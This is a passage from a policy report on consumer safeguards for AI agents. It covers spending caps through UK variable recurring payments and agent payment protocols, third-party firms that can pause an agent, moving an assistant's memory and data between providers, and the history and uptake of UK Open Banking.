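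No one can edit the amounts in an existing consent. Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments*, a guide for the public, says customers can change a permission at any time, but under the technical standard a new amount needs a new consent and a fresh sign-in at the bank. This stops a payment firm, or a thief using its token, from raising the cap, but it also stops a well-meaning firm from lowering it without the customer. The firm could delete the consent, but only if it had created it.

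Another weakness, which matters more for agents, is that the limit applies to each consent separately, and a customer can give any number of consents, even to pay the same recipient. If the teacher approved two consents of £200 a month for the same agent, the agent could spend £400 a month without breaking either limit. A consent can also have no end date, and the bank is not allowed to cut off the firm just because the consent has gone unused. A useful cap on an agent would have to add up its spending across every way it can pay.

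VRP use is growing. Joachim, a data scientist at Open Banking Limited, reports that sweeping VRPs grew 98% in 2025. They made up 7.73 million of the 40.16 million open banking payments in June 2026, or 19%, according to Open Banking Limited. VRPs of all kinds had accounted for 16% in late 2025, according to *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025), a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator.

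Nearly all of that is people moving money between their own accounts, so it is weak evidence of how they would use a cap on shopping. Commercial VRPs are much newer. The first took place in November 2025 and involved the energy supplier Utilita, according to The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* (2026). The UK Payments Initiative, an industry company founded by 31 firms, launched a shared scheme on 2 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative UK banks and fintechs launch new payment scheme* (2026). The first uses are utility bills, financial services and payments to government. Subscriptions and general online shopping are to follow, according to IT Brief UK.

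The Payments Association, a trade body, considers commercial VRPs well suited to agents that make repeated purchases within set limits. It also points out that regulators have not yet clarified who is accountable when an agent makes a payment on its own.

VRPs would give an outside party the most control if that party were the payment firm. Suppose the teacher's monitoring firm had a payment licence and set up the consent with her bank. The agent would have to ask the firm to pay for each purchase. The firm could hold a suspicious payment until morning, apply stricter rules than the bank's cap, or delete the consent. The AI provider would only have to let the agent pay this way. For now, this wouldn't work for groceries or train tickets, because the scheme doesn't cover them.

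She could get some of the same protection today by letting the agent pay only from a second current account with no overdraft. A sweeping VRP could top up the account by at most £200 a month, and the agent could never spend more than the balance. The sweeping rules exclude transfers made for online purchases, so a top-up triggered by each order would probably break them. A regular transfer to a spending account looks acceptable, and Open Banking Limited gives a very similar example.

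### A £200 budget, payment by payment

Suppose commercial VRPs did cover shops, and the teacher gave her agent a household budget capped at £50 per payment and £200 per calendar month, starting on the first of the month. The bank would treat the agent's purchases as follows.

| Purchase | Month's total if the bank allowed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £45 | £45 | Paid |
| £48 | £93 | Paid |
| £50 | £143 | Paid, because it equals the payment cap |
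| £40 | £183 | Paid |
| £20 | £203 | Refused by the monthly cap |
| £60 | £243 | Refused by the payment cap |

The £60 purchase would also break the monthly cap, but it would fail even if it were the first purchase of the month. The payment firm would learn why from the bank's reply. Nationwide, a UK building society that takes part in open banking, gives developers an error that identifies which limit a payment has broken. An agent that received this information could look for something cheaper or ask the teacher.

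The refused payments do not count towards the monthly total, so £17 remains. If the teacher returned the £48 item for a refund, she would still have £17 left, because refunds do not restore the allowance under the UK rules. If she had set up the consent on 16 November, the bank would have allowed only £100 for the rest of that month and refused the £50 purchase.

Suppose the agent orders £15 of printer paper, which is within the budget. The shop accepts the order, but the monitoring firm pauses the agent before the payment goes through.

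If the payment instruction is still with the provider or the payment firm, that company holds it back. The month's total stays at £183, and the shop will probably cancel the unpaid order after a while. If the instruction has reached the bank, the payment may well go through. In that case the total rises to £198 and the paper arrives, which may surprise a customer who believed the agent had stopped.

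A worse case is when the bank pays but the confirmation arrives after the pause has cut the agent off. When the teacher resumes the agent the next day, its records show an order without a payment, and it may try to pay again. Here the monthly cap would block the second £15, which would bring the total to £213, but earlier in the month the payment would have gone through. Asking the bank what happened to the first payment before sending another would prevent this. The UK rules allow a payment firm to make that check even after the customer has withdrawn her consent. A specification for pausing agents would need to require the check when an agent resumes.

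### Limits in the agent payment schemes

Card networks and AI companies are building their own ways for agents to pay, which differ in how much of the spending limit is enforced outside the assistant.

AP2 is the most explicit about limits. The user approves a mandate, a digitally signed document that records what the agent may do. If she won't be present for the purchase, the mandate can set conditions, such as a range for the amount, a total budget, a list of permitted shops and how often the agent may pay. The agent drafts the mandate from its conversation with her, but she approves it on a separate screen that no language model controls. The provider of the payment credential, such as a bank or a digital wallet, then checks each payment against the conditions. The protocol also lets a trusted agent company sign for her, in which case the shop and the bank rely on that company's assurance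 that she agreed.

AP2's budget is a running total for the whole mandate, with no monthly reset, so the simplest way to cap spending at £200 a month would be to issue a new mandate each month. Giving each mandate a short expiry date also follows the protocol's advice that a mandate should last no longer than the task requires.

AP2 also restricts who can see the limit. The shop receives a mandate that covers the goods, while the payment conditions go to the credential supplier, the card network and the shop's payment processor. This protects the buyer's bargaining position, because a shop that knew the teacher would pay up to £150 for a hotel room might have little reason to offer it for £120. The separation is weaker when one company plays several roles, which the protocol allows. For example, a large retailer may process its own payments.

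Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which is developing common standards for payments by agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes it as a tamper-proof record of what the user approved. The record should help settle disputes about whether an agent exceeded its instructions.

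The Agentic Commerce Protocol, launched by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe in September 2025, connects an assistant to a shop's checkout. As first published, it had the assistant's company obtain a payment token for one shop, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The maximum comes from the basket that the shopper has just confirmed, so it guards against overcharging on one order but doesn't limit total spending across a month of small orders.

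Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop's server verify that a request comes from a genuine agent but does not carry the details of what the user authorised, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a research note on agent payments. *Agent Payments Protocol*, an unofficial blog about commerce standards, reported in June 2026 that Visa had also connected its agent payments to ChatGPT.

| Scheme | Who sets the limit | Who can see it | Can an outsider change it? |
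|---|---|---|---|
| UK variable recurring payments | The customer, with the payment firm | Customer, payment firm, bank | No, but the payment firm can delete a consent it created |
| Agent Payments Protocol | The user, from the agent's draft | Credential supplier, network, payment processor | Not without a newly signed mandate |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The assistant's company, from the confirmed basket | Assistant's company, payment processor | It has no monthly limit to change |
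| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | It identifies agents and sets no limit | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | The user | Depends on the scheme that uses it | Unclear |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user, by approving each purchase | User, OpenAI | No |

None of these schemes has an obvious place for the teacher's monitoring firm. AP2 comes closest, because it lets any company in the payment chain challenge a payment and send the user back to confirm it. A bank that supplied the credential could stop a purchase and ask the teacher about it. A parental-control firm or a daughter would have to become one of those companies or persuade one to act.

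### Computing and subscriptions

An agent can also run up costs that a payment cap would catch late or not at all. It may use paid computing from its own provider or a cloud company, and the bill may come at the end of the month. If an agent repeats a failing task all night, the teacher owes the money by morning, even if the cap later blocks payment of the bill.

The company that supplies the computing can cap an agent's spending on it, because the company meters use as it happens and can stop at a set amount. Some AI providers already offer caps on their own charges. Anthropic, for example, has let subscribers who buy extra use of Claude set a monthly limit on it. A mandate could require every provider to offer such a limit and to let an authorised third party lower it. The mandate could not easily limit spending on cloud companies and other services that an agent signs up to, unless it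 covered them as well.

Subscriptions cause the same problem more slowly. A £10 monthly service passes a £50 payment cap and uses little of a £200 monthly cap, but a year's contract commits the teacher to £120. Blocking later payments does not end the contract. AP2 lets the user set a maximum number of repeat payments, which limits the money paid out, but someone still has to cancel the contract. It would be better to count the full commitment against the cap when the agent signs up, or to require the agent to ask the user before agreeing to anything that renews.

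### What assistants let users and outsiders do now

The main assistants mainly ask the user's permission before risky actions, as ChatGPT Wallet does, and let the user interrupt a task, as ChatGPT's agent does. When Google introduced Gemini Agent in November 2025, it promised that the agent would ask before buying anything or sending messages, and that users could take over at any time. Anthropic designed its browser agent for Claude, which it began testing in August 2025, to ask before purchases and to let users withdraw its access to particular websites.

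These controls work well for someone who is watching, but they are much less useful to the person in the proposal's central case, whose agent runs while she sleeps. A standing spending cap would suit her better, but ChatGPT Wallet launched without one.

Outside parties have very little access to controls for pausing an agent or capping its spending. OpenAI's parental controls, launched in September 2025, let a parent with a linked account set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT, which is in effect a scheduled pause controlled by someone else. But the parent has to use OpenAI's own tool and cannot appoint an independent firm to run it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to publish an interface that would let a firm chosen by an ordinary customer pause her agent or set its spending limit.

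Business customers can give outside firms more access. Since 2024 OpenAI has offered large organisations an interface that lets outside compliance firms collect records of employees' ChatGPT conversations. The employer chooses the firm, and OpenAI gives it access. The interface was built for record-keeping, not for stopping agents, but it shows that a large provider can give independent firms continuous access to accounts when the customers asking for it are valuable enough.

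## How would a user's data and agent move to another provider?

A monitoring firm needs only one provider's cooperation to pause an agent, but a transfer requires cooperation between two providers that compete for the same customer, and every service the agent uses must accept the new provider. So far, the only part of a transfer that the large assistants have made fairly easy is exporting a copy of the data.

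### What can move

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) is a US non-profit that builds tools for moving personal data between online services. Its paper *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness": the tools the model can use, its memory, the user's files, and the rules that limit what it may do. The retired teacher doesn't need to take the model with her, because the new provider has its own. Almost everything she would miss is in the harness. She can copy some of it, the new service has to translate some into a form it can use, and she has to rebuild the rest.

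| What the user has | How it would move | What the move may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Copy | Links between chats and files |
| Files | Copy | The projects or chats they belonged to |
| Custom instructions | Copy, then adjust | Wording that suited the old model |
| Stored memory | Translate | Dates, context, and rules on when to use each item |
| Inferred profile | Mostly rebuild | Whatever the old provider never showed the user |
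| Scheduled tasks | Translate the instructions | Triggers and links to apps |
| Connections to other services | Rebuild | The sign-ins |
| Permissions | Rebuild from a list | The other services' consent |

A stored memory is an entry that the user can usually read, such as "allergic to nuts". The inferred profile is whatever else the service has concluded from her behaviour, for example that she tends to accept the first hotel it suggests. The provider may never have recorded these conclusions as text, so there may be nothing to copy. A new assistant that receives her old conversations can draw its own conclusions from them, though not necessarily the same ones.

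A scheduled task would probably transfer to another provider only in part. The instruction "order the usual groceries every Thursday" would move, but access to the supermarket account would not. Task sharing in ChatGPT, available since August 2026, has the same limit. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, the recipient gets the instructions and can make an independent copy, but has to connect their own apps.

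Connections to other services are the hardest part to move. When the teacher linked her email, her email company issued an access token to her old provider. Another company can't use that token. If it could, anyone who got hold of her export could open her inbox. Bendinelli expects connections to move easily, perhaps with their settings and permissions, because most assistants connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed. That seems right for the settings. A file could record that the old agent was allowed to read email but not send it, and the new provider could request the same access. The teacher would still have to sign in to her email account and approve the request.

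### Why a memory may be worth less elsewhere

A language model retains nothing from one answer to the next. As IAPP's *A view from DC* explains, the app around the model provides the memory, partly by storing past exchanges as embeddings. These are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that the app can find related passages later. One embedding system can't use another's numbers, so the new provider needs the original text to compute its own.

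Even if a note's text transfers, it can have a different effect in the new assistant. Suppose the teacher once complained that her assistant rambled, and it stored "keep answers short". That note might lead an assistant that is already brief to leave the cancellation terms out of a hotel summary. Some notes also lose the reasons behind them. "Prefers aisle seats" is less useful than the conversation in which she explained that her knee is bad. From that conversation, an assistant would also know to avoid stairs.

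The Data Transfer Initiative's *future of AI portability* (2025) warns that differences between models may make ported data produce different inferences and behaviour, and gives this as the reason for starting with conversation history. Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how much worse an assistant gets after a move, so there is little evidence on whether users can switch providers without losing quality. A simple test would be to give two assistants the same memories and errands and compare what they book.

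### What the main assistants offer

In December 2025, Bendinelli wrote that no chatbot let users import their data. Anthropic introduced a memory import within a few months, and Google followed in March 2026, as Engadget's *Google Gemini now lets you import your chats and data* reported. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that by October 2026 both Google and Meta accepted chat files from other services, while Claude accepted a memory summary instead.

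ChatGPT's export is a ZIP file containing the user's conversations in JSON, a text format that other software can read, along with uploaded files, account data and a viewer that opens in a browser. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Epoch AI, a research group with a tool that analyses these files, tells users to expect the link within minutes or hours, so seven days is probably the slow end. OpenAI doesn't offer the self-service export to Business and Enterprise customers, who have to ask whoever manages their workspace.

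Claude also exports conversations by emailed link. To move memory, the user pastes Anthropic's prompt into the old assistant, then pastes the reply into Claude. The prompt asks for every stored memory in the user's own words, with dates. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises this as taking under a minute, but its *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

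Gemini accepts memory by the same copy-and-paste method, and it also takes whole chat histories, which users can then continue in Gemini. Users can upload up to five ZIP files a day, each no larger than 5 GB, and processing may take a day (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). In April 2026 the tool was closed to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. That excluded the teacher, along with most of the people who have a legal right to data portability. Google was still promoting the tool in November (*ICYMI*, 2026).

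*換AI不用重教一次* (蘇, 2026), a guide in the Taiwanese magazine Business Next, explains how to move memory, chats and "Skills" (reusable sets of instructions) between Claude and ChatGPT in either direction. The limits depend on the user's plan, device and account.

All of these are one-off transfers. If the teacher tried a new assistant for a month while keeping the old one, the two assistants' memories would start to diverge on the first day, and she would have to repeat the transfer to sync them again. The tools also give an authorised third party no role. OpenAI's download link works only for someone signed in to the account that requested it, so the monitoring firm could fetch the file only by using the teacher's password.

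Providers have a commercial reason to build import tools, which bring in customers, but much less reason to maintain good export tools. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) welcomes the memory tools but says users may not always be able to export the raw data as well. Exports and direct connections are better targets than imports for regulators who want to act where the market is least likely to help.

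### Shared formats

Without a common format, each assistant needs separate software, called an adapter, to read each competitor's files. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) and Inflection, an AI company, have developed a shared format for conversations called the AI Conversation Schema. According to DTI's *AI & Data Portability*, it covers messages, context and metadata. An assistant that adopted it would need one adapter instead of one per competitor.

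DTI has also published five principles for AI services. Users should be able to download their data or have it sent directly to another service. The data should include whatever personalises the assistant, but not the model or its training data. Providers should use open standards on a reciprocal basis, avoid unduly restrictive terms, and check the security of the services they exchange data with. To help with these security checks, DTI runs a Data Trust Registry, which vets whether companies that receive data store it safely and use it as their consent screens describe. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta are among DTI's partners and help fund it through dues, but DTI describes its daily work as independent.

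Memory is further behind. In February 2026 a developer working alone published an open format for it, which *Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026) describes as an equivalent of vCard, the format that lets people move address books between phones. But a format is of little use until large providers read and write it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards, hosts a community group on agent memory. According to W3C's *Charter — AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026), such a group cannot issue W3C standards, so the work would have to move to a different kind of group with a new charter before it could become one.

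*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is aimed at accountability more than switching. It defines a record of an agent's session that others could verify as truthful, which the teacher's monitoring firm would find more useful than a folder of old chats. It is an early draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and was due to expire in August 2026 unless renewed.

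*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes a hub that holds the user's conversations, summaries and tool logs, and that every assistant reads from and writes to. The user could then switch by disconnecting one assistant and connecting another, without moving much of their data. However, they would depend on the hub instead, and a single break-in there would expose everything it holds.

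### What the law already requires

Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a structured, commonly used and machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. The UK has kept the same right, and companies normally have a month to respond. EU regulators interpret "provided" to include data a company observes as someone uses its service, but not conclusions the company draws. The right therefore covers the nut allergy, which the teacher mentioned herself, but probably not a note that she is careless with money. She could ask to see that note under the separate right of access, but the provider wouldn't have to supply it in a form that another assistant could import.

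Article 20 also lets her have the data sent directly to another company where this is technically feasible. DTI finds that few companies have built the means to do this, and doubts that any AI provider could still plausibly claim it is too technically difficult.

Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act comes much closer to a control interface. According to the European Commission, a gatekeeper must give users, and third parties they authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the data those users have provided or generated. A user can already let an outside company collect her Google Search history through an interface for up to 180 days per authorisation. Google's parent, Alphabet, has added an option to receive new data daily, weekly or monthly after a single request, according to the Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

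At the end of 2025, this rule covered 23 services from seven companies, and none of the services was an AI assistant. Google is one of the seven, but the rule applies only to its designated services, which did not include Gemini. Bendinelli thinks ChatGPT probably exceeds the thresholds of 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. According to the Data Transfer Initiative's *Our regular regulatory roundup*, the Commission has made it a priority to monitor whether to designate AI services as virtual assistants. If it designated ChatGPT, the teacher's counterpart in Dublin could give her monitoring firm a live copy of her conversations without any new legislation, but she still could not have the firm pause anything.

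The EU's Data Act instead works through contracts, and since 12 September 2025 has required providers of "data processing services" to help customers leave. According to Mondaq's *Managing SaaS contracts under the EU Data Act*, the notice period is at most two months, and the customer then has up to 30 days to move data and digital assets, with help from third parties she approves. Charges for switching must end by 12 January 2027. The Act's recitals include information about settings and access rights among those digital assets. This is the closest current law comes to moving an agent's permissions, but moving a record of a permission does not make the permission work at the new provider.

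It is uncertain whether the EU Data Act's switching rules cover a £20-a-month AI subscription. RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* notes that the definition of covered services is broad and includes software used online, though not every IT service. Business subscriptions to an assistant seem likely to qualify. Paid consumer accounts may well qualify too, since the Act doesn't limit customers to businesses, but free accounts are less clear. At least one AI service acts as though the rules apply. *Switching and Data Portability at nele.ai* (2026) lists which data customers can and can't take. The law firm Taylor Wessing found patchy awareness among customers and no immediate sign that national regulators were preparing to enforce the rules. The Commission has also proposed lighter switching duties for some smaller providers.

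In the United States, Utah and South Dakota have each passed a Digital Choice Act. Utah's took effect in July 2026, and South Dakota's takes effect in July 2027. Both laws require social media platforms to support direct transfers of a user's data, including the social graph (the user's connections), to other services. Neither covers AI assistants. Bills in California and Virginia would also cover AI conversation histories. DTI expects California's bill to matter most because technology companies often apply that state's rules nationwide.

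The UK government named digital markets as a priority for its smart data powers in March 2026, and in May it promised to consult on a scheme. It has since asked for views on using a public register or trust mark to certify data intermediaries, which are firms that manage people's data on their behalf. The teacher's monitoring firm might one day apply for certification.

### How many people used earlier rights

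Probably few users transfer their data directly to another provider, although the evidence is thin. The GDPR right to data portability has existed since 2018, but the Data Transfer Initiative's *Consultation on the first review of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reported that few organisations had built direct transfers. It credited the Digital Markets Act with a big improvement in the tools but found no "big bang" in uptake, and described many uses as still in development. The Commission's account of Article 6(9) in its 2026 report also describes better tools but gives no number of users.

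Low use could mean that people don't want to move their data, or that other services couldn't import what they downloaded. An empirical study cited in *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) points to the second explanation. Syrmoudis and colleagues examined 182 online services in 2021 and found that the largest ones offered more complete exports and better imports than their smaller competitors. A user leaving a large service for a small one could export her data but find that the small one couldn't import it.

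Vetting has been another obstacle. A small developer that wanted to receive data under the Digital Markets Act could have to go through up to seven approval processes, one for each gatekeeper, and repeat many of them every year. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) groups the main barriers into poor usability, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between services.

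AI may change this. DTI believes demand is now rising, and points to people who switch assistants because of a company's values and to others who give OpenClaw, an open-source agent, all their files and passwords, which DTI considers "wildly insecure". These are impressions, and DTI exists to promote data transfers, but the sudden competition to build import tools suggests that Google, Meta and Anthropic also see some demand.

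### One move from start to finish

Suppose the retired teacher decides to move her household agent from ChatGPT to Claude.

When a ChatGPT user requests a data export, OpenAI may check that she owns the account, so she needs access to her email or phone. If she has changed her number and forgotten her password, the move may stall here. The download link can take days to arrive and may expire before she uses it, in which case she has to request another. The file also might not open. In June 2026, one user reported in *ChatGPT data export ZIP downloads are incomplete/corrupted and cannot be extracted* that three downloads had all failed. OpenAI advises people with this problem to try its separate privacy portal.

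The next step is to map the data from one service's structure to the other's. Claude's import tool takes a memory summary, so the teacher keeps the ZIP file on her laptop as an archive and pastes Anthropic's prompt into ChatGPT to get a list of what it remembers. ChatGPT's model writes this list as it writes any other answer, so it may omit an entry or get one wrong, and its assurance that the list is complete isn't proof. Claude then keeps what it judges useful, favouring information about work. Because the teacher is retired, it may leave out details such as her allergy, her bad knee and her favourite supermarket, so she has to read through the result and add anything missing by hand.

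Exported chats can be hard for another service to import. According to a developer's notes, *ChatGPT Export Format*, ChatGPT stores each conversation as a branching structure rather than a simple list, and refers to files by internal codes. If a user edited a question halfway through a chat, the importing software has to decide which version to follow. If it can't match the codes to the files, attachments such as a boiler manual will be missing from the imported conversation.

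She then sets up her tasks again and signs in to her email, calendar, supermarket and railway accounts to reconnect them. The new agent may ask for broader permissions than the old one had, such as sending email as well as reading it, and she may not notice after several approval screens. A well-designed transfer would show her the old permissions beside the new requests and highlight any differences.

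Her protections don't transfer either. The monitoring firm's permission applied only to her ChatGPT account, so she has to authorise the firm again at the new provider, and until she does, nobody can pause the new agent. If the provider enforces her £600 monthly limit, the count restarts at zero when she moves, so the old and new agents could together spend more than £600 in a month, as they could with two separate bank consents.

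Running both agents at once can also duplicate tasks. If she leaves Thursday's grocery order running in ChatGPT while she tests it in Claude, she will get two deliveries. She should pause the old agent before starting the new one, and keep the old account until she knows that everything works.

She deletes her old account last. First she checks for refunds and unfinished bookings, then she withdraws the old agent's access in the security settings of each connected service, removes her card and cancels the subscription. Deleting the account first could leave the old agent with access to a shop that hasn't been notified. If she deletes her chats before checking the export, she can't get them back from OpenAI.

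A direct transfer between providers could spare the user much of this work, such as dealing with the expired link, the damaged file and the unreliable list. She would still have to complete the sign-ins, and probably should, because each one gives her a chance to refuse.

### Other people in the file

The teacher's export also contains information about her daughter, her neighbours and a former pupil who wrote to her for advice. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* lists the people and places in a user's life among the things Claude remembers. When Google launched its import tool, its *Make the switch* (2026) presented an understanding of the user's relationships as one of the benefits. An assistant with access to the teacher's inbox may have summarised emails from people who have never used an AI service.

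The other people mentioned in a user's data have not agreed to the move. Under Article 20 of the GDPR, a transfer must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, and EU regulators have advised that the company receiving the data should not use other people's information for its own purposes, such as marketing to them. This is hard to enforce when the data is free text. A bank can remove a column of other people's account numbers, but a daughter's illness might appear in a conversation about train times. Google's terms allow it to train its models on imported chats, and the daughter has no setting to refuse this.

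Users can reduce the problem if they think of it. Anthropic lets them edit its prompt to leave out sensitive information. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, has built a tool to show that AI data can be moved more privately, and the company Fabric offers one that turns exported archives into context for an agent on the user's own computer. But removing information about other people can make the memory less useful. The most private line in the teacher's memory is also one of the most useful: "Ring Anna before booking anything in May, because of her treatment."

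The sensible default for a mandate may be to transfer the user's own settings, instructions and preferences automatically, and full conversations only when she asks. A monitoring firm that watches for duplicate bookings does not need Anna's name or diagnosis.

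## How did PSD2 and UK Open Banking open bank accounts, and who used them?

Until the late 2010s, many European bank customers could give an outside firm access to their accounts only by sharing their password. To let a budgeting app read their transactions, for example, they typed their online banking password into the app.

### Screen scraping

The app then logged in to the bank's website as the customer and copied the balances and transactions from the pages, a practice called screen scraping. Some payment firms used the same method to fill in the transfer form when a customer bought something online. The customer couldn't limit the firm to one account, or let it view the account without also letting it make payments.

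The method was also fragile. In Australia, where it is still used, a change to a bank's website can cause days or even weeks of disruption for businesses that depend on scraping, according to the Australian Treasury's *Pro-competition market enabling infrastructure* (2025). Customers who share their passwords break their bank's terms and may lose some protection against unauthorised payments.

The firms usually logged in without identifying themselves, so a bank could not easily tell a budgeting app from a fraudster. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023), banks often regarded this as close to hacking and blocked the firms, which no regulator supervised. The Commission still thought their services were useful, partly because shops pay less to accept a payment straight from a bank account than a card payment. PSD2 put the firms under supervision and gave them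 a legal right of access, so banks could no longer simply block them.

AI accounts are at roughly this stage now, with some people handing over their passwords and some companies blocking agents.

### Reading accounts and making payments

PSD2 regulates two services. An account information service reads data from a customer's payment accounts, for example to show accounts at three banks in one app or to let a lender check her income. A payment initiation service sends her bank an order to pay someone from her account, which lets a shop offer an alternative to cards.

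A firm that wants to offer either service needs authorisation from a national financial regulator, which examines its security, governance and risk management. It also needs the customer's consent and may use only the data the service requires. Banks must give access to any authorised firm the customer chooses. They cannot require a contract for access, which in practice means they cannot charge for it.

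### One connection from consent to expiry

Suppose the teacher wants a budgeting app to read her current account. The app shows her which data it would collect, such as balances and the past year's transactions, and why. If she agrees, the app's server sends her bank a list of that data. The server also presents a digital certificate, which the bank uses to confirm the company's identity and licence.

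The app then passes her to the bank's own app or website, where she proves her identity with two of the following: something she knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as her fingerprint). The bank asks which accounts she wants to share.

When she finishes, the bank sends the budgeting app a single-use code, which the app's server exchanges for an access token. The token typically lasts minutes or an hour, so a thief who copied it would have little time to use it. The server also receives a longer-lived refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. The bank checks both the certificate and the token at every request. When the teacher is not using the app, the app is normally allowed to request data at most four times a day.

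The connection expires unless the customer renews it. The original EU rules required customers to sign in at their bank again every 90 days, and an app stopped updating if they didn't. The EU lengthened the interval to 180 days in 2023. Since 2022, UK customers have been able to reconfirm their consent in the app every 90 days without going back to the bank. Customers can also end the connection at any time.

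Payments work differently, because an ordinary permission covers only one payment. At her bank, the teacher approves a fixed amount to a named recipient, and the approval is valid only for that amount and recipient. Variable recurring payments are the exception.

### Many interfaces in the EU, one standard in the UK

PSD2 and its technical rules set out what a bank's interface had to achieve but not how to build it. A bank could create a dedicated interface or let firms that identified themselves use its ordinary customer website. Industry groups wrote several competing specifications, such as the Berlin Group's, which banks in many countries adopted, and STET's in France. Banks could implement the same specification differently. Authorised firms told the Commission that some interfaces were unreliable and that others left out data the firms needed.

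A budgeting app with customers across Europe might have to connect to hundreds of banks, test each connection and repair it when the bank changed something. Few start-ups could afford that, so many bought access from aggregators, which build the connections once and sell access to all of them through one interface. This avoids duplicated work, but the app has to pay the aggregator for access that lawmakers meant to be free.

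Some aggregators also serve companies without a licence. A credit-scoring company, for example, can ask a licensed aggregator to collect a customer's data and pass it on. The aggregator has to tell the customer it is involved, but she may not understand why a company she has never heard of appears on her bank's approval page.

*The platformization of banking in Sweden* (Mansour, 2025) reports how Swedish banks and financial technology firms described their experience of PSD2. Aggregators had made it easier for small firms to enter the market, and some sold help with legal compliance as well as data. But the firms complained that banks offered only minimal interfaces, and that customers who had never heard of open banking distrusted it. Mansour attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of central coordination. The study is qualitative, so it is better evidence of what problems the companies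 had than of how common those problems were.

The UK applied both PSD2 and a competition order. After investigating retail banking, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that banks should serve their customers better. In 2017 it ordered the nine largest to set up and fund one body, now called Open Banking Limited, and to adopt a common standard. A firm that built to the standard could connect to all nine, which held most of the country's current accounts. Smaller banks had to meet only the PSD2 requirements for account access, though many chose the same standard.

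Open Banking Limited also publishes how well the banks' interfaces perform. In September 2022, fewer than 1% of requests to the nine banks failed. The UK had 110 regulated third parties in November 2019 and 212 by the end of September 2022. The 30-country European Economic Area (EEA) had 124 in 2019 and 353 at the end of 2022.

The UK alone had about 60% as many licensed firms as the EEA. The single standard probably helped, and the European Commission thinks the UK's approach led to less fragmentation, a more advanced market and somewhat higher adoption. But London already had a large financial technology industry, and after Brexit European firms needed separate British permission. The count also includes firms with hardly any customers. The comparison therefore supports a common standard but doesn't establish how much difference it made.

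### Seven years to reach one customer in five

UK Open Banking launched in January 2018. Three years later, 1 in 17 digitally active customers used it. The figures below come from Open Banking Limited and cover the nine banks.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 1 in 17 | Share of digitally active customers |
| March 2025 | 13.3 million, or 18.4% | People and small businesses with online access who were active that month |
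| July 2025 | 15.16 million | Connections |
| December 2025 | 16.5 million | Connections |
| June 2026 | 18.81 million | Connections |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | All payments since launch |

Open Banking Limited's *Adoption Analysis* counts customers as active if they used a data connection during the month or made a payment. This test is fairly demanding because it excludes people who connected an app once and forgot about it. The report rounds 18.4% up to 1 in 5.

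The number of people using open banking is less certain. Open Banking Limited announced in September 2025 that 15.16 million people and businesses used it, "nearly one in three UK adults". It also said it cannot identify someone who uses services through more than one bank brand, so its figure counts connections rather than individual users. Someone who linked accounts at Barclays and Nationwide to the same app would count twice.

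The March 2025 figures suggest that this matters. If 13.3 million is 18.4% of the total, the total is about 72 million, well above the number of adults in the UK. Small businesses account for some of the difference, but much of it must come from people with accounts at several banks. If the total has stayed about the same, the 18.81 million connections in June 2026 were about 26% of it. Connections had fallen by 4.2% since May.

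### What people used it for

Early growth came from services that read accounts. Small businesses used them to feed bank transactions into accounting software, and consumers used budgeting apps. Use of these services levelled off in 2022 and 2023, and Money Dashboard, a well-known budgeting app, closed in October 2023. Use recovered later, and Open Banking Limited thinks this may be partly because Apple began using open banking to show bank balances in its Wallet app.

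Payments overtook data sharing in the middle of 2023 and have led the growth since. HMRC, the UK tax authority, received 1.3 million open banking payments worth £4.7 billion in January 2025. Even then, tax made up only about 5% of that month's open banking payments. People also used open banking to pay off credit cards, add money to investment accounts, and buy flights and takeaways.

The nine banks processed 27.2 million payments in March 2025 and 40.16 million in June 2026. Open Banking Limited announced the billionth payment in July 2026, eight and a half years after the launch. According to Joachim, there were 351 million payments in 2025, 57% more than in 2024, so the two years together account for more than half of the billion.

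People in the UK still pay by card far more often than through open banking. The Commission compared about 6 million open banking payments in the UK in June 2022 with 2.1 billion card payments, a ratio of 0.3%. Even if card payments had not grown since then, open banking payments in June 2026 would be less than 2% of card payments.

Slow growth may be normal for a service like open banking. Forrester's *Open Banking Adoption Is On The Cusp Of Robust Growth In Europe* found that its uptake had matched that of mobile banking and mobile payments at a similar point after launch.

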